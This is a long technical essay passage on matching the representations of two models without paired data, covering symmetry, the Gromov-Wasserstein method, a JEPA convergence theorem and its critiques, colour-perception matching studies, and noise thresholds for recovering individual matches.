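Even when the underlying distribution is symmetric, there can be exactly one translation if the two models encode the same items. Suppose they both encode the same 2,000 points from an evenly covered sphere, and someone shuffles one of the lists. The sphere has infinitely many symmetries, but the sample almost certainly has none. Even three random points form a triangle with three unequal sides, which matches its copy in only one way. Syrota and colleagues prove that the true matching is the unique optimum in this case, whatever symmetries the underlying distribution has. In their test, they recovered the rotation exactly from as few as three selected points, even when the sphere was evenly covered.

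If each model instead has its own random sample of the sphere, no point in one list has a partner in the other, so the matching can use only the overall shape and density. When the sphere is evenly covered, every rotation fits equally well, and larger samples do not help. If the data have no symmetry, the best Gromov-Wasserstein matching approaches the true correspondence as the samples grow, but Syrota and colleagues have no result on how quickly this happens.

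In their experiments with different priors, the method ranked the right partner first for at least 99% of test images, for both digits and clothing, when both samples contained the same images in shuffled order. When the samples shared no images, accuracy was 95.5% for digits and 87.1% for clothing, while the best competing method without pairs or labels reached 57.1% and 6.5%. Using straight-line distances for the matching step reduced accuracy on the shuffled images to 35% and 68%, so a wrong distance can reduce accuracy more than having no images in common.

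A successful match on shuffled items is weaker evidence than a successful match on separate samples, because it may depend on accidental irregularities in the one set of items that both models encoded. Two language models that each have a concept for every common word are closer to the shuffled case, except that noise prevents their distances from agreeing exactly. Two vision models trained on different photographs are closer to the case of separate samples.

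### Training methods that create symmetry

Some training methods push representations towards the symmetry that makes translation ambiguous. Contrastive training, the method in Huh and colleagues' idealised argument, tends to spread vectors evenly over a sphere. LeJEPA, a more recent method, pushes them towards a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in every direction. Every rotation and reflection preserves both shapes. Syrota and colleagues point out that where these methods give two models a shared straight-line or angular distance, they do so through this symmetry. The training that makes the geometries agree therefore also makes it hard to tell which rotation relates them.

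A related step called whitening has a milder effect. It gives every coordinate an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and removes correlations between coordinates. Whitening turns the rectangle of concepts into a square, which has eight symmetries instead of four, but with the fifth concept included there is still only one translation. Whitening equalizes the average spread in all directions but leaves finer irregularities. Real networks also reach these targets only approximately, so a matching method has more irregularities to use. Pullback distances don't depend on how evenly a model spreads its vectors, so a model can be symmetric by straight-line distance but not by pullback distance.

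### What the convergence theorem proves

According to the theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, image and text encoders agree up to a rotation if their training pairs join the same states of the world equally often. (In this literature, "rotation" includes reflections.) A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, tries to give nearly the same vector to both members of a positive pair, meaning two views that belong together, such as two captions of one photograph. Whitening, or some other constraint, stops it from giving every input the same one. The whitened version minimises

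E ‖h(z) − h(z′)‖², subject to E h = 0 and E hhᵀ = I,

where z and z′ are the states of the world behind the two views and h gives each state a vector with k entries.

The proof assumes a finite world in which every picture and every caption identifies the world's state exactly. Both encoders then solve the same problem, so they must agree up to rotation if that problem's solution is unique up to rotation.

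The argument then depends on the uniqueness condition, which the paper proves for whitened JEPAs when the positive pairs have a spectral gap. The two whitened encoders below illustrate what a gap does. Each maps three equally common states (dog, wolf and jellyfish) to vectors with a single entry.

| | Dog | Wolf | Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder f | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Encoder g | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

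Suppose one positive pair in ten joins a dog to a wolf, and the rest join two views of the same animal. Encoder g has a loss of zero because it gives dogs and wolves the same value. Encoder f gives them values 2.45 apart, so its loss is 0.1 × 2.45² = 0.6. Only g and its mirror image −g minimize the loss, so the solution is unique up to rotation. The spectral gap is the difference in loss between the best direction and the next best.

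When two modalities pair states differently, the paper bounds the mismatch that remains after the best rotation. The bound is proportional to the difference between the two sets of pairs, divided by the gap. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the mismatch never exceeded 18% of this bound.

### Two objections to the theorem

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the gap disappears if we take literally the informal description, in the paper it criticises, of good positive pairs as two observations of one scene. In that paper's idealised world, every such pair joins a state to itself. Encoder f then incurs no penalty either, since it never has to give a dog and a wolf similar values. An image model could learn f while a text model learned g, and both would be perfect solutions. Encoder f places the jellyfish halfway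 between dog and wolf, while g gives dog and wolf the same value. The mean squared difference between f and g is 2 with or without a sign flip, which is the largest possible value after the best rotation.

Li proves that uniqueness fails in this way whenever k is less than the number of states minus one. With at least 2k + 1 states, two perfect solutions can be as far apart as whitening allows. For 60 states and k = 8, the perfect solutions form a 436-dimensional family, and rotations of any one solution account for only 28 of those dimensions.

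The theorem is still true as formally stated. The statement allows positive pairs that join different but related states, and the theorem holds for them as long as the solution is unique. Li argues that under the same-scene reading, the condition never holds in the cases that matter, so the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem does not cover the experiments on either reading, because a caption describes only part of a picture, as the JEPA paper acknowledges. One could reply that real captions are vague enough to fit several scenes, which might link different states and restore a gap. Li grants that the criticism of the theorem would not apply where someone measures such links. Until then, the experiments support the practical claim that better pairs improve alignment, but they do not test the theorem.

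The other objection concerns LeJEPA, which the paper's training runs used. LeJEPA replaces strict whitening with a penalty for departing from a Gaussian distribution, and for this version the proof assumes uniqueness. In *Good Views Are Not Enough*, Xu (2026) constructs cases where that assumption fails. In the smallest, two scenes have two observations each. An encoder that ignores differences within a scene produces only two values, which fit a Gaussian poorly. Spreading the four observations over four values reduces the Gaussian penalty by more than it increases the penalty for separating views of the same scene. The total loss falls below 0.369, while every encoder that records only the scene has a loss above 0.417.

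Every best solution in this example therefore separates two observations of at least one scene. Swapping those two observations gives an equally good solution that no sign flip can produce, so uniqueness up to rotation fails. Xu's worlds are artificial and the proofs hold for particular settings of the penalty, so they don't show that real encoders behave this way. But they show that the theorem's assumption must be proved separately for the method used in practice. The result for strict whitening with a spectral gap still stands.

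Language models have a weaker guarantee. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* shows that training to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) determines even an ideal model's representation at best up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch and skew a space as well as rotate it, so two ideal language models may disagree on distances, and the next-token objective alone would not explain any agreement.

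### How many pairs settle the rotation

Even where the theorem applies, it establishes that a rotation exists but does not determine which one. Every rotation of a whitened representation has the same averages and covariances, so these statistics cannot identify the right one from unpaired data. Finer structure sometimes can, and the JEPA paper reports finding the rotation without pairs, using the method of Schnaus and colleagues.

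The alternative is to use known pairs, and the number needed depends on how many symmetries remain. The bare rectangle needs one pair, because fixing any corner fixes the rest. An evenly covered sphere needs three. The first leaves rotations about the known point, the second leaves one reflection, and the third rules out that reflection, provided that the point lies off its plane. Syrota and colleagues show that, in general, d + 1 pairs fix an isometry of a d-dimensional surface. The points must be in general position, which in a flat plane means not all on one line, and close enough together that the shortest paths between them are unique.

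Whitened vectors with k entries need only k pairs, because their average is already known to be zero. Li notes that k − 1 pairs leave a single reflection undetermined. With r pairs, the undetermined part of the rotation has (k − r)(k − r − 1)/2 dimensions. For a text encoder whose vectors have 384 entries, like the smaller one in the JEPA paper, 300 exact pairs would leave 3,486 dimensions undetermined, and 384 would leave none.

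## Symmetric regions and interchangeable concepts

Real data rarely has an exact symmetry, but a matching method can still return a wrong translation that fits almost as well as the true one. This is more likely when the difference in fit is small relative to the noise in the distances.

### How close to symmetric is too close

An exact global symmetry, such as a half turn of the bare rectangle, moves most or all of the concepts without changing any distances. An approximate global symmetry also moves most of them, but it changes some distances slightly. A local symmetry exchanges a few concepts, perhaps only two, and leaves the rest where they are. It can also be exact or approximate.

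The same calculation tests all of these. Let S be the suspected symmetry, and add up the squared changes it makes to the distances:

D = Σ ( d(i, j) − d(S(i), S(j)) )², over all i < j.

Suppose the second model's distances equal the first model's plus independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. Applying S before the true correspondence then raises the total squared mismatch by D on average, which raises the Gromov-Wasserstein cost by 2D/n². The errors make this rise vary, with a standard deviation of 2s√D. If S is not exact, the wrong matching therefore fits better than the true one with probability

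Φ( −√D / 2s ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If S is exact, D is 0 and the two matchings always tie.

In the rectangle with a fifth concept one unit from a corner, reflecting the corners left to right gives D = 10.3, and swapping the fifth concept with the corner beside it gives D = 3.2. If s is 0.5, the reflection beats the true matching less than once in a thousand times, but the swap does so about once in 27.

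The gap between a global exchange and a swap of two concepts widens in larger sets. Among 1,000 concepts, a global exchange can alter every distance, while a swap alters about 0.4% of them. If the altered distances change by the same typical amount, √D is about 16 times larger for the global exchange. This relies on the errors being independent. If one model places the wolf too near the cat, many of the wolf's distances have related errors, and comparing the wolf with more concepts does not average them away.

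When two models encode different samples, the differences between the samples also act as noise. One can then repeat the matching on fresh samples to check whether correct matchings have a lower matching error than incorrect ones.

### Faces and their mirror images

Syrota and colleagues made this comparison with CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. Flipping the photographs left to right only rearranges their pixels, so it preserves the distance between any two photographs. A face and its mirror image are also about equally likely to occur, so the flip is very nearly a symmetry of the data.

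The experiment used seven pairs of models and five random draws of photographs for each pair, 35 draws in all. In each draw, the method received 7,500 photographs from each model, with none in common. It found the true alignment in 28 draws. To find out what happened in the other seven, the researchers flipped every test photograph, encoded the flipped versions with both models, and checked whether the translation sent each face to its own mirror image.

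| Draws | Number | Right photograph ranked first | Mirror image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 28 | 94.7–99.5% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Failed | 7 | 5.4–11.3% | 90.5–99.2% |

Every failed draw recovered the mirror alignment about as accurately as the successful draws recovered the true one. The models did represent a face and its reflection differently, since within a single model a face's own mirror image was the nearest flipped photograph for only 10–12% of faces. In a control using handwritten digits, which are not mirror-symmetric, fewer than 1% were matched to their mirror images.

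These failures were not apparent from the cost. With the Gromov-Wasserstein cost alone, 10 of the 35 draws failed, with costs between 0.0103 and 0.0108, while the successful draws had costs between 0.0104 and 0.0106. Rerunning the search and keeping the lowest-cost answer would therefore not reliably select the true alignment. Starting the search from the lists of distances corrected three of the ten failed draws and caused no new failures.

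A method with no information about left and right should succeed about half the time. The rate of 28 in 35 suggests that the photographs contain a slight asymmetry that the method can use, although the 35 draws are not independent because they share models. One known pair would probably be enough to choose between the two alignments if the face in it were visibly lopsided.

### Months and weekdays

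Some sets of words are nearly symmetric because of the way people use them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, set out to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle. They start from how often words occur near each other:

M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear close together in a text, and P_i is the probability of word i. M is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word, and with enough dimensions the inner products of these vectors approximate M. If M depends only on the number of months between two months, the paper proves that the entries of each month's vector are sines and cosines of its position in the year. The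 slowest of these waves, which usually has the largest amplitude, forms a circle.

If the months fitted this description exactly, moving every month forward by the same number of places would change no distances, and neither would reversing the order of the year. Together, these changes mean that 24 of the 479,001,600 possible matchings would preserve every distance. For the seven days of the week, 14 of 5,040 would. Marking Saturday and Sunday as the weekend would reduce the 14 to two: the true matching and a reversal that swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday, and Thursday with Tuesday.

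Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how well the months fit, using 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The average value of M at each interval explained 87% of the variation in M between individual pairs of months. The median angle between neighbouring months on the main circle was 31 degrees, compared with 30 for perfect spacing. The remaining 13% of the variation might identify the months if two models shared it, but some of it is presumably sampling noise.

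One irregularity among the months is that "May" is spelled like the verb "may". Karkada and colleagues left May out of some analyses. They also found that when a prompt makes clear that May is a month, a language model's representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. The ambiguity could help a matching method when the context doesn't resolve it, because singling out May leaves only one wrong matching, a reversal that swaps April with June, March with July and so on.

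Other words also help distinguish the months. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order, because other seasonal words supplied the missing information. Because of these ties, shifting the months while leaving every other word in place changes many of their distances to those words.

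Larger shifts of the months change their distances from "ski" more. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1, and "ski" lies halfway between the centre and January. Shifting the months by half a year gives D = 5.6, but shifting them by one month gives only 0.40. If s is 0.3, the half-year shift almost never fits better than the true matching, while the one-month shift does so about 15% of the time. Reversing the order of the months while keeping January and July in place gives D = 0. This reversal exchanges April with October, so another word, such as "Easter", is needed to rule it out.

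A larger rotation could also move the seasonal words, taking June to December and "beach" to "ski". The paper's simplified model of seasonal vocabulary spaces the words evenly around the year, so rotating them all together preserves the structure. Real vocabulary is probably less even, since Christmas has no equally prominent counterpart in June. The evidence on months covers the symmetry of text statistics and of individual models' representations, so it is an inference that a matching method would confuse the months of two models. Whether it would depends on how the mismatch such a rotation introduces compares with the differences between the models.

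Symmetric statistics do not always make individual concepts interchangeable. In Storan and colleagues' account, how often the names of two stars or other celestial objects occur together depends roughly on the angle between the objects in the sky, so rotating the whole sky leaves the rule unchanged. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the months. Embeddings built from four astronomy books agreed with the true positions at an average cosine of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. Even if the rule held exactly, most rotations would move a star to a place with no star, whereas months are evenly spaced, so each shift moves every month to another month.

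### Opposites

Opposites tend to be close together in word embeddings because they fit into the same sentences. For example, coffee, water and weather can all be hot or cold. A translation that swaps two such words therefore matches the geometry almost as well as the correct one, as with dogs and wolves.

For a swap of two concepts a and b, the formula for D becomes

D = 2 Σ ( d(a, m) − d(b, m) )²,

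where the sum runs over every other concept m. The swap is therefore exact when every other concept is equally far from a and b, even if a and b are far apart. In a word embedding that reproduces M, this happens when the two words have equally long vectors and the same value of M with every other word. "Hot" and "cold" are unlikely to pass this test, because "oven" goes with one and "ice" with the other.

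Exchanging many opposites at once is harder to rule out. If "hot" changes places with "cold", "oven" with "freezer" and "summer" with "winter", the distances within this set may hardly change. Only a concept at one end that has no counterpart at the other breaks the symmetry. Absolute zero is one example, because temperature has a lowest value but no highest one.

Storan and colleagues measured something similar in music. They counted which chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales and examined the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords. A model that assumed only the interval between two chords matters, not the key, explained 83.0% of the variation in M. Adding the assumption that inversion, which turns major chords into minor ones and vice versa, makes no difference reduced this only to 82.2%, with 19 free parameters instead of 26. By this measure, major and minor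 chords are almost interchangeable as groups.

If chord frequencies are available for both models, a matching method might still use them to tell apart two chords that have the same role in M. M measures co-occurrence relative to what the chords' frequencies would predict, so two chords can have the same role even if one is much more common.

### Conveying left and right by description

The science writer Martin Gardner discussed an extreme case of interchangeable opposites, which he called the Ozma problem after Project Ozma, an early search for signals from extraterrestrials. Suppose we are in radio contact with a distant civilisation and want to explain which side we call left. There is no object that we can both see, and we may not send anything that already has a handedness, such as a circularly polarised signal.

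Describing our bodies doesn't help. We can say that the heart is on the left, but the listeners have never seen a human, and a mirror-image human has all the same distances between its parts. We can define left by clockwise, or clockwise by the direction a screw advances, but reflecting the whole description leaves every relation intact. A matching method has the same difficulty with the mirrored faces.

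Until the 1950s, physicists had no experiment that could settle the matter, because the known laws of physics seemed to work equally well in a mirror. In 1956, Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues cooled radioactive cobalt-60 to near absolute zero and aligned the spins of its nuclei with a magnetic field. The decaying nuclei emitted more electrons in the direction opposite to their spin than along it. In a mirror image of the experiment, more electrons would be emitted along the spin. This failure of mirror symmetry is called parity violation.

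We could therefore tell the listeners to repeat the experiment and look at the nuclei from the side most of the electrons fly towards. Seen from there, the nuclei spin in the direction we call clockwise. Once the listeners know which way is clockwise, they can work out left and right.

The method fails if the listeners are made of antimatter, because anti-cobalt would give the opposite answer. Reflecting the world and swapping matter with antimatter at the same time is much closer to an exact symmetry than reflection alone, but it is still only approximate. In 1964, physicists found a small violation of it in the decay of particles called kaons. A longer message could therefore also establish which kind of matter the listeners are made of.

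Parity violation thus breaks the symmetry as the small extra bump on the sphere does, but only because both parties can observe it. If one party could not observe radioactive decay, knowing the law would not help. Ordinary text has many cruder asymmetries. For example, most people are right-handed, and "right" also means "correct". So two English language models are unlikely to confuse the words "left" and "right" for the reason that made the face models confuse the two sides.

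### The inverted spectrum

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen recalls a thought experiment, one version of which John Locke described. A tomato might look to Anna the way fresh grass looks to Ben, and grass might look to her the way a tomato looks to him. Because they learned the colour words from the same objects, both would call the tomato red. The question is whether anything could reveal the difference.

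Similarity judgments could reveal a red-green swap between Anna's and Ben's experiences only if the space of colours is asymmetric. If swapping the reds with the greens, and adjusting the other colours accordingly, preserved every similarity, Anna and Ben would rate all pairs of colours alike. If the swap changed some similarities, their ratings would differ, and matching their experiences by similarity alone would tend to pair the colour Anna sees in a tomato with the colour Ben sees in grass.

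Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, applied Gromov-Wasserstein matching to such ratings. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably with red-green deficiencies, to judge online how different two colours looked. The 93 colours formed 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162, so the researchers pooled the ratings of randomly chosen groups of 128 people and estimated a set of distances for each group. They matched two groups at a time without using the colours' identities, kept whichever of 200 attempts best preserved the distances, and checked the matches against the true colours. They repeated this for 20 pairs of groups in each comparison.

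| Groups compared | Correlation of distances (one example) | True colour ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 0.88 | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Within each kind of vision, the true colour was nearly always among the best five candidates, so most wrong matches were close to the right one. If the ratings had been nearly symmetric, many attempts should have produced a rotated or reflected arrangement, as with the faces. The ratings therefore seem asymmetric enough to identify most colours at least approximately.

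Matching between the two kinds of vision almost completely failed. The researchers think this is because reddish and greenish colours lie close together for colour-blind people and far apart for others, even though the two arrangements are similar overall, with a correlation of 0.66. That correlation doesn't by itself imply failure, because in the researchers' simulations, pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7 produced results ranging from nearly perfect matching to chance level.

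The same contrast appeared in an earlier comparison with language models and standard colour scales. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) matched the average ratings of all the typical viewers with four other sets of distances for the 93 colours. Two came from OpenAI language models, which received each colour as a code for its amounts of red, green and blue. The other two came from the numerical colour scales RGB and LAB. LAB is designed to make distances follow perceived differences.

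| Compared with typical viewers | Correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB had a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but a lower matching rate, and GPT-4 had a much higher matching rate than LAB despite a similar correlation. Averages over 426 people are less noisy than averages over 128, and the two experiments prepared the distances differently, so the 91% does not show that GPT-4 resembles people more closely than people resemble each other.

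We can learn little about Anna and Ben as individuals from the results for people. The groups were random samples from one population, so if a tenth of people had inverted colour experience, about a tenth of each group would too. The groups' averages would therefore match whether or not such people existed. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the study's senior researchers, acknowledges in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the team could not say anything about individual differences. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals reliably would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

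The researchers treat a perfect match between Anna and Ben as necessary, but not sufficient, for the two to have the same experiences. They point out that GPT-4's ratings match human ones, but that this is no reason to think it experiences colour. Allen goes further and argues that Anna could see every colour differently from Ben even if their experiences had the same structure.

Brain recordings leave the same gap. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes a study in which Andreas Bartels and Michael Bannert recorded the brain activity of 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows, and used the recordings to predict which colour a person was seeing. The researchers knew which colour had produced each of the initial recordings, so their method relied on known pairs. The responses varied little from person to person, but Bartels says such findings can't show how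 it feels to see red.

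## Near-isometries and the loss of individual matches

In a large set of concepts, the most common near-symmetry swaps close neighbours. Even when almost every distance is the same in two models to within a few per cent, it can be impossible to tell, for most close neighbours, which concept matches which. Whether a concept can be matched individually depends on how large the differences between the models are relative to the gap between that concept and its neighbours.

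### Worst-case and average distortion

A near-isometry is a translation that preserves distances up to a stated error. For a matching m, the worst-case distortion is the largest error in any distance,

max | d_X(i, j) − d_Y(m(i), m(j)) |, over all i and j.

The average distortion is the square root of the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, which is the average squared error. The average distortion can be far smaller than the worst-case distortion, because a few badly placed concepts affect only a few of the distances.

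A small enough worst-case distortion still guarantees a unique translation. Suppose two matchings, A and B, both have a worst-case distortion of at most ε. Mapping X to Y with A and back with B rearranges the concepts of X without changing any distance by more than 2ε. So if every rearrangement of X changes some distance by more than 2ε, only one matching can have a distortion of ε or less. In the rectangle with a fifth concept one unit from a corner, every rearrangement changes some distance by at least 1. If every distance between those five concepts differs by less than 0.5 between two models, the true correspondence is the only matching that keeps every error below 0.5.

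This guarantee rarely applies to large sets. Swapping two neighbours a distance δ apart changes no distance by more than δ, so ε would have to be less than half the smallest gap in the set. Suppose every concept is paired with a close neighbour, at most δ away. Swapping the concepts in every pair makes every match wrong but changes no distance by more than 2δ. A matching can therefore have a tiny distortion, by either measure, and no correct matches.

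### Ten thousand points in a square

Model X consists of 10,000 points placed at random in a square with sides of length 1. Model Y consists of the same points, each moved by a random error with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 in each coordinate, with their labels shuffled. Suppose we even know the correct rigid map, so the two sets of coordinates already line up except for these errors, and only the labels are missing.

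The distances in the two models agree almost perfectly. Between two random points in the square, the distance averages 0.52 and has a variance of 0.0615. Each endpoint's error shifts it along the line between the points with variance σ², so the distance changes with variance 2σ², or 0.0002. The correlation between the true pairs' distances is therefore

√( 0.0615 / (0.0615 + 0.0002) ) ≈ 0.998.

To match a point of Y, we pick the nearest point of X. This is correct if no other point is closer than the true partner. The true partner is at a distance r with probability density (r/σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²). A circle of radius r contains nπr² other points on average, so it contains none with probability exp(−nπr²), ignoring the edges of the square. Multiplying the two and integrating over r gives

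P(correct) = 1 / (1 + 2πnσ²).

Here nσ² is 1, so the probability is 1/7.28, or about 14%. The noise moves a point by 0.0125 on average, while the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is 0.005.

The wrong matches are near misses. On average, 6.3 of the 9,999 wrong candidates (0.06%) are closer than the true partner, and the true partner is among the nearest ten 77% of the time. Most of the wrong colour matches between groups with typical vision were near misses too.

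The table repeats the calculation with fewer points and with more dimensions, keeping the same noise in each coordinate.

| Points | Dimensions | Correlation of distances | Nearest point is the true partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.998 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.998 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.998 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.998 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.998 | 99% |

The correlation is insensitive to the difference because it depends on typical distances, not on the gaps between neighbours. Adding points to a square shrinks these gaps. If the number of points stays the same, adding dimensions spreads the points farther apart, and the gaps grow faster than the noise.

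### How much noise a matching can survive

Statisticians have worked out how much noise is too much to recover the matches in a similar model. The model draws n points from a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, then adds noise of size σ to each coordinate and shuffles the points. In *Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings*, Kunisky and Niles-Weed (2021) assumed that the two sets' coordinates line up and studied the one-to-one matching with the smallest total squared distance. A computer can find this matching exactly in about n³ steps, so its errors come from the noise, not a failed search.

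When d is much smaller than log n (the natural logarithm), they found that the matching is exactly right if σ is far below n^(−2/d), and right for all but a vanishing share of the points if σ is far below n^(−1/d). A rough count explains both thresholds. About nr^d points lie within a small distance r of a given point, so a typical nearest neighbour is about n^(−1/d) away. The whole set has about n²r^d pairs closer than r, so the closest pair is about n^(−2/d) apart. Noise between the two thresholds causes mismatches only among unusually close pairs, and the number of errors is about σ^d n².

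For 10,000 points in two dimensions, the thresholds are 0.0001 and 0.01, so the noise in the square is at the level where errors stop being rare. Requiring a one-to-one matching can raise the share of correct matches above 14%, but not enough to get nearly every match right. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models* that in a fixed number of dimensions, no method, even one given the coordinates, can get nearly every match right unless σ is far below n^(−1/d).

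When d is much larger than log n, the noise can be larger than the signal. To see why, score each candidate by its inner product with the noisy point. The true partner scores about d. A wrong candidate's score averages zero, with a standard deviation of about σ√d when σ is large, and the highest of n such scores is about σ√(2d log n). The true partner therefore usually wins if

σ² < d / (2 log n).

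Getting every match right requires about n² comparisons to come out correctly instead of n, which replaces the 2 with a 4. Kunisky and Niles-Weed proved that this stricter condition is sufficient. They also conjectured that their matching would get a fixed share of points wrong as soon as the noise exceeded this limit. Dai and colleagues later disproved the conjecture, as *Sharp Statistical Thresholds for Attributed Gaussian Graph Matching* (2026) recounts. Between the two limits, errors occur, but the share of wrong matches tends to zero as n grows.

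Wee, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* that above the looser limit, no method can recover any fixed share of the matches, or even locate the partners better than it could by ignoring the correspondence. They also showed that adding a third noisy copy of the same points raises the tolerable σ² by a third, because matches among three copies must be consistent with each other. A third model of the same concepts might therefore make a translation recoverable when two models are not enough.

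For 10,000 points in 300 dimensions, the looser limit, taken at face value, allows σ to be about 4. At that noise level, the inner products in the two models would correlate at only about 0.06, yet nearly every match could still be right. In the square, a correlation of 0.998 was not enough to recover the matches. We can therefore learn little about recoverability from a similarity score unless we also know how many items there are and how many dimensions they really occupy.

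### When the rotation is unknown too

When two models are trained independently, a method usually has to find the rotation between them as well as the matching. In low dimensions this hardly changes the limits, because the rotation has few unknowns and thousands of points help to determine it. Wang and colleagues showed that the same two thresholds apply when a method is given only the distances or inner products within each cloud.

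In *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs*, Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024) asked how far the chosen partner is from the true one instead of counting correct matches. In low dimensions, the rotation and an approximate matching can in principle be recovered whenever σ is far below 1/√d, however many points there are. With a million points in the square, the nearest point would be the true partner only 0.16% of the time, but it would typically lie within about 0.02 of the true partner. A translation can therefore place a concept accurately but almost never identify its exact match.

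This difference disappears in high dimensions, where random points are all far from one another and a wrong match is always a large mistake. Earlier work by Even and colleagues guaranteed nearly complete recovery only as the noise shrank to zero, and not with a fast method. In *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts*, Niu, Schramm and Xu (2026) gave a method that runs in polynomial time (the number of steps grows as a fixed power of n). It gets every match right if the squared correlation ρ² between corresponding coordinates exceeds about 0.58, which corresponds to noise of up to 0.85. They also showed that a method with unlimited computing time could tolerate much more noise.

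*Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that recovers every match using only whether each pair of items is more similar than some cutoff. It works at any fixed positive correlation, provided that the number of dimensions is at least a large enough power of log n. Exact distances are therefore not always necessary, which is encouraging if models agree on which things are related but not on how closely. However, the method is impractical because it tries every possible set of K starting pairs, and K must exceed 1/r⁴, where r is the correlation between the two sets of yes-or-no answers. If r is 0.5, K is at least 17, and the method takes around 10⁷⁶ steps for 10,000 items.

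These theorems also assume that the concepts are scattered independently, which makes close neighbours very rare in high dimensions. Real vocabularies have many close neighbours, such as "couch" and "sofa", which are probably close together in any number of dimensions. If the gap between two concepts is δ, the noise moves one of them closer to the other's position than to its own with probability Φ(−δ/2σ). This probability doesn't depend on the dimension, because only the error along the line between the two concepts matters. It is 16% for a gap of 2σ and about 0.1% for a gap of 6σ. Many matches can therefore be unreliable even when the average threshold is favourable, mostly those among near-synonyms and closely related kinds.

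### A best match that is unique and wrong

With random noise, two different matchings almost never fit equally well, so the best matching of the 10,000 points is unique, although many of its matches are wrong. Retrained copies of a single model share a vocabulary, so we can pair their items by name and average them. If their errors are independent, averaging 100 copies of model Y would reduce σ to 0.001 and raise the success rate from 14% to 94%.

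Averaging does not help when the two models differ systematically. Suppose an image model places dogs close to wolves because they look alike, while a text model places dogs close to cats because people write about both as pets.

| Distance between | Image model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 1 | 2 |
| dog and cat | 2 | 1 |
| wolf and cat | 3 | 3 |

Under the true correspondence, two of the three distances differ by 1. The only matching that preserves all three exactly pairs dog with dog, wolf with cat and cat with wolf, so a perfect search with unlimited data would always return this wrong answer. A smaller disagreement can cause the same error. If the wolf–cat distance stays at 3 and the other two distances still add up to 3, the wrong matching fits better whenever the text model places dogs even slightly closer to cats than to wolves.

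Other concepts may correct the error. "Pack", "howl" and "purr" could help match the wolf and the cat correctly, if both models represent those concepts similarly. But if the image model groups everything by appearance and the text model groups everything by use, the errors are related and may reinforce each other. Shi and colleagues observed that vision and language models differ in which things they place closer together, which suggests that some of their mismatch is of this kind. So a low cost and a unique optimum do not show that a translation is right, and confirming it requires known pairs or some other outside check.

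Some systematic differences have a simple form that a method can estimate and undo. *Exact Permutation Recovery Under Unknown Scalar Affine Transformation* (2026) considers two clouds that differ by an unknown scale and shift as well as by noise. Matching them directly can fail no matter how far apart the points in each cloud are. For example, if points on a line are 10 units apart and the second cloud has moved by 10, the nearest point is usually the true partner's neighbour. The paper's method therefore estimates the scale and shift before matching. No such formula is available for the difference between two models that group animals by different criteria.

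### Word translation from 2018 to 2020

In the earliest large tests of these ideas, researchers trained word vectors separately in two languages and tried to build a bilingual dictionary by matching the words using only the geometry. The success rates are out of date because the models were small by current standards, but the experiments separated several causes of failure that still matter.

Conneau and colleagues' method, which attracted the most attention, trained a map from one language to the other until a classifier could no longer tell the mapped words from the second language's own words. It then refined the map using pairs of words that were each other's nearest neighbours. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) reached comparable accuracy by minimising the Gromov-Wasserstein cost directly. Both methods depended on the two languages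 having nearly the same geometry.

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested that assumption in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. They took ten samples of common English nouns with their Spanish translations and linked each word to its nearest neighbour. The English and Spanish networks of links had the same shape in only one sample. A single changed neighbour is enough to fail this test, so the result rules out an isomorphism but not a useful near-isometry. They also ran the method of Conneau and colleagues on new languages and compared it with a version that started from words spelled identically in both languages.

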